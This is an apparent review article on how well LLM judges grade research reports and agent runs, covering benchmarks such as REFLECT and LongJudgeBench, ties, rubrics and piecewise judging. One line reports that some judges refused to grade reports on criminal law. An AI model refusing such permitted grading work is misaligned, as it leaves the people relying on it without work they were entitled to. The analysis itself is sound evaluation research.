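The best results were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. Wang and colleagues conclude that models built for coding and tool use make the strongest judges, because GPT-5.3-Codex led on tool use and reports. But it did poorly on reasoning, and it beat GPT-OSS-120B on reports by two cases out of 200.

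A tie counts as a failure, so 50% is not the chance level for these percentages. A judge that gave both versions the same score in 60% of pairs and guessed in the rest would be right only 20% of the time. Qwen3-32B did not score the original higher in any of the 140 reasoning cases. With random scores and no ties, it would have been right about 70 times, so it almost certainly gave most pairs equal scores.

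A tie can mean that the judge missed the error, or that it detected it but treated it as too minor to change the score. One planted error only changes "admits" to "admit". A sensible reader might well give both versions the same mark out of five.

Other research suggests that ties are a general problem when judges score reports one at a time. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' scores often clustered at 80 and 85 out of 100. When judges compared two reports directly, their accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 50.6% to 80.0%. Other LLM judges determined the correct answers by applying the original benchmarks' criteria, with a human check, so the gain shows better agreement with those judges rather than better detection of known errors.

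Direct comparison also gave some of the best results in REFLECT, especially when the judge reasoned before answering, but it cost more. Comparison is easier in REFLECT than in practice because the two versions differ in a single passage, so a judge that sees both can look for the difference. Two systems' reports on the same question differ throughout.

The judges were current in spring 2026 or older, and there don't seem to be published REFLECT results for newer ones. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges, but on software fixes and customer service conversations rather than research answers.

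### What the judges could look up

Wang and colleagues don't describe giving the judges a search tool or the pages a report cites, so grading of the final reports appears to be closed-book. In one copy, the planted error changes a fertilizer from selenate to selenite, a different selenium compound. A judge without search can catch this only from memory. In another copy, two citation numbers are swapped, which is hard to detect without opening the sources.

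Search would probably help with such cases, but they don't account for most of the failures. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best judge of reports, failed on 105 of the 200, and 65 of those failures were in coverage, relevance, expression or coherence, where a judge needs little beyond the question and the report. It caught 52% of the errors involving facts, evidence and citations, slightly more than the 44% it caught of the others.

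The tool-use cases suggest the same. A research run records what the tools returned, so the judge should have the evidence available. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge at catching wrong citations and unsupported facts, caught only 28 of 54.

### Judging in smaller pieces

The researchers also had four models judge one step of a run or one passage of a report at a time. The table gives the results when the models used a rubric.

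| Judge | Reasoning, whole run | Reasoning, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |

Every judge improved, by 6 to 31 points with a rubric and by 3 to 34 without one. The claim in the paper's abstract that even the best judges stay below 55% is true only when they judge the whole run or report.

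An error changes the score more when it makes up a larger share of the text, so ties should be less common. The method may also have shown the judge where the error was, since Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to making the altered step or passage "directly visible". In ordinary grading nobody knows where the errors are, so a judge would have to score every passage, and false alarms in the sound ones could cancel out some of the benefit.

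Judges that read the whole text were better at catching reports that drifted off topic, and reflections that summarized earlier results without changing the plan. A paragraph about online course design may look fine by itself but be off topic in a report about why Ethiopian universities adopt digital tools. But judges caught repeated searches better one step at a time, probably because the prompt for judging a step includes all the earlier steps, so the judge could still see that the system had run the search before.

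### Rubrics in reports and in research runs

The rubrics in REFLECT are short lists of general qualities, the same for every question. They made all four judges more accurate on final reports. With the rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 32.5% on whole reports and from 23.2% to 56.9% on single passages.

Part of this gain may come from the rubric allowing more possible scores. The rubric for research runs asks for four scores from 1 to 5, so their average can take 17 values, while the single overall score without a rubric runs from 1 to 10. If the report rubric works the same way, it makes ties less likely even if the judge notices nothing more.

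Rubrics had mixed effects on the judging of research runs. A rubric raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 22.9% to 37.1% on whole runs but made almost no difference on single steps. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring several qualities over a long run overloads weaker judges, which is consistent with these figures. Asking judges to reason before scoring helped mainly when stronger judges scored final reports.

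### Picking the best of several

Developers also use judges to choose the best of several drafts. REFLECT tested this by placing each original among four to seven flawed copies and checking whether the judge scored the original above all of them. Accuracy fell, most of all on research runs.

Some decline is inevitable. If a judge scores the original above any one flawed copy 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will place the original above all four only 41% of the time. The decline still matters in practice, because a good score on pairs can overstate how often the judge will pick the right draft from among several.

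### Judges on long outputs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., June 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests judges against human verdicts instead of planted errors. Its documents average over 9,000 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. The researchers tested eight judges, each with and without a rubric and a reference such as an expert's report. The table gives the average percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones.

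| What the judge received | DeepResearch Bench reports | Newly collected reports | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and output only | 54.8 | 41.8 | 53.3 |
| Rubric | 70.8 | 47.9 | 55.7 |
| Reference | 62.7 | 42.1 | 58.7 |
| Both | 70.3 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%. Chen and colleagues describe the overall average of 56.4% as only slightly better than guessing. But as in REFLECT, 50% isn't the right baseline for every task. Where people preferred one document, the judge is marked wrong if it calls a tie or gives no valid answer.

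Rubrics helped most on the DeepResearch Bench reports, perhaps because the rubrics showed the judge which qualities people had scored. They lowered average accuracy on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews. Accuracy fell with length on the newly collected reports but peaked in the second-shortest quarter of the DeepResearch Bench reports, so length alone didn't explain which reports were hard to judge.

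Qwen3-Max, as a judge, overrated a long report that barely answered the user's question. The user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report explained the software at length but spent only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. A judge could detect this problem without outside facts.

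In the other case, the user asked about Streamable HTTP, a recent communication method from Anthropic, but the report mainly described an older form of streaming. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. The judge lacked knowledge that a search might have supplied.

Other failures had little to do with the content. When the researchers swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice in 56% of pairs. Some documents exceeded a judge's input limit with a rubric and a reference added, and some judges refused to grade reports on criminal law.

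### One clear criterion

The same models do much better when told exactly what to check. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave judges a research report and a single criterion, and asked whether the report met it. The 1,615 cases use criteria from ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Bench II and a similar benchmark. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

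| Judge | Original scored above flawed report (REFLECT) | Single criteria judged correctly (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5 | 88.9 |

People scored 94.5 on the criteria, so the best judge was about as reliable as they were. The two columns use different measures, so their scores can't be subtracted, but ties alone probably don't explain such a large contrast. The four judges also rank in reverse order from one column to the other. With so few models that may be chance, but it is a reason not to choose a judge for one task by its score on the other.

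Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, including requirements for the "most up-to-date" information with no fixed date. The high scores therefore apply to criteria that a judge can check from the material it has. They don't show that the judge can write good criteria or find a fault that no criterion mentions.

The judges' remaining mistakes were mainly accepting a report that met only part of a criterion or adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On average, any two of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their mistakes. Combining different judges could therefore correct many errors that repeated votes by one judge would miss.

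Narrow questions may also reduce the need for an expensive judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight judges could tell whether a source was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. The differences between the judges on support were too small to be statistically reliable.

### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

A judge can fail because it has poor criteria, lacks the necessary evidence, or overlooks something in the report. Search can help with missing evidence, but it won't make a judge read the report more carefully.

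*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) isolates the effect of missing evidence by giving the same judge an answer with and without its source. In one case, a system had found three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but answered that it couldn't estimate the cost from them. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages. Once it had them, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

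In Kumar and colleagues' test, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% on a set of such claims without the source and 78% to 80% with it, so even with the source they were wrong about a fifth of the time. The judges' prices differ by a factor of at least ten, yet the weakest judge with the source beat the best judge without it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) similarly finds that judges need the actual responses from a medical records system to catch errors that don't show in an agent's final answer.

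Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong choices between reports and found that in 33 the judge had used different criteria from the benchmark's. Only four came from gaps in the judge's knowledge, and another four from overlooking missing or invented references. It is hard to tell whether the 33 choices reflect poor criteria or legitimate disagreement, because calling them wrong assumes that the benchmark weighted each quality correctly, and experts often disagree about those weights.

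Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, provide the clearest evidence that judges overlook errors. They planted errors in notes of medical consultations and gave judges the full transcript, so no evidence was missing. Across eight ways of prompting, judges distinguished the flawed note from the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where chance is 50%.

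A missing fact leaves nothing in the note for the judge to examine. Rewording the open question, tuning it automatically and taking repeated votes didn't solve this. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, because it replaced a vague question about omissions with specific checks. The most sensitive version still flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and it also flagged 6% of the complete ones.
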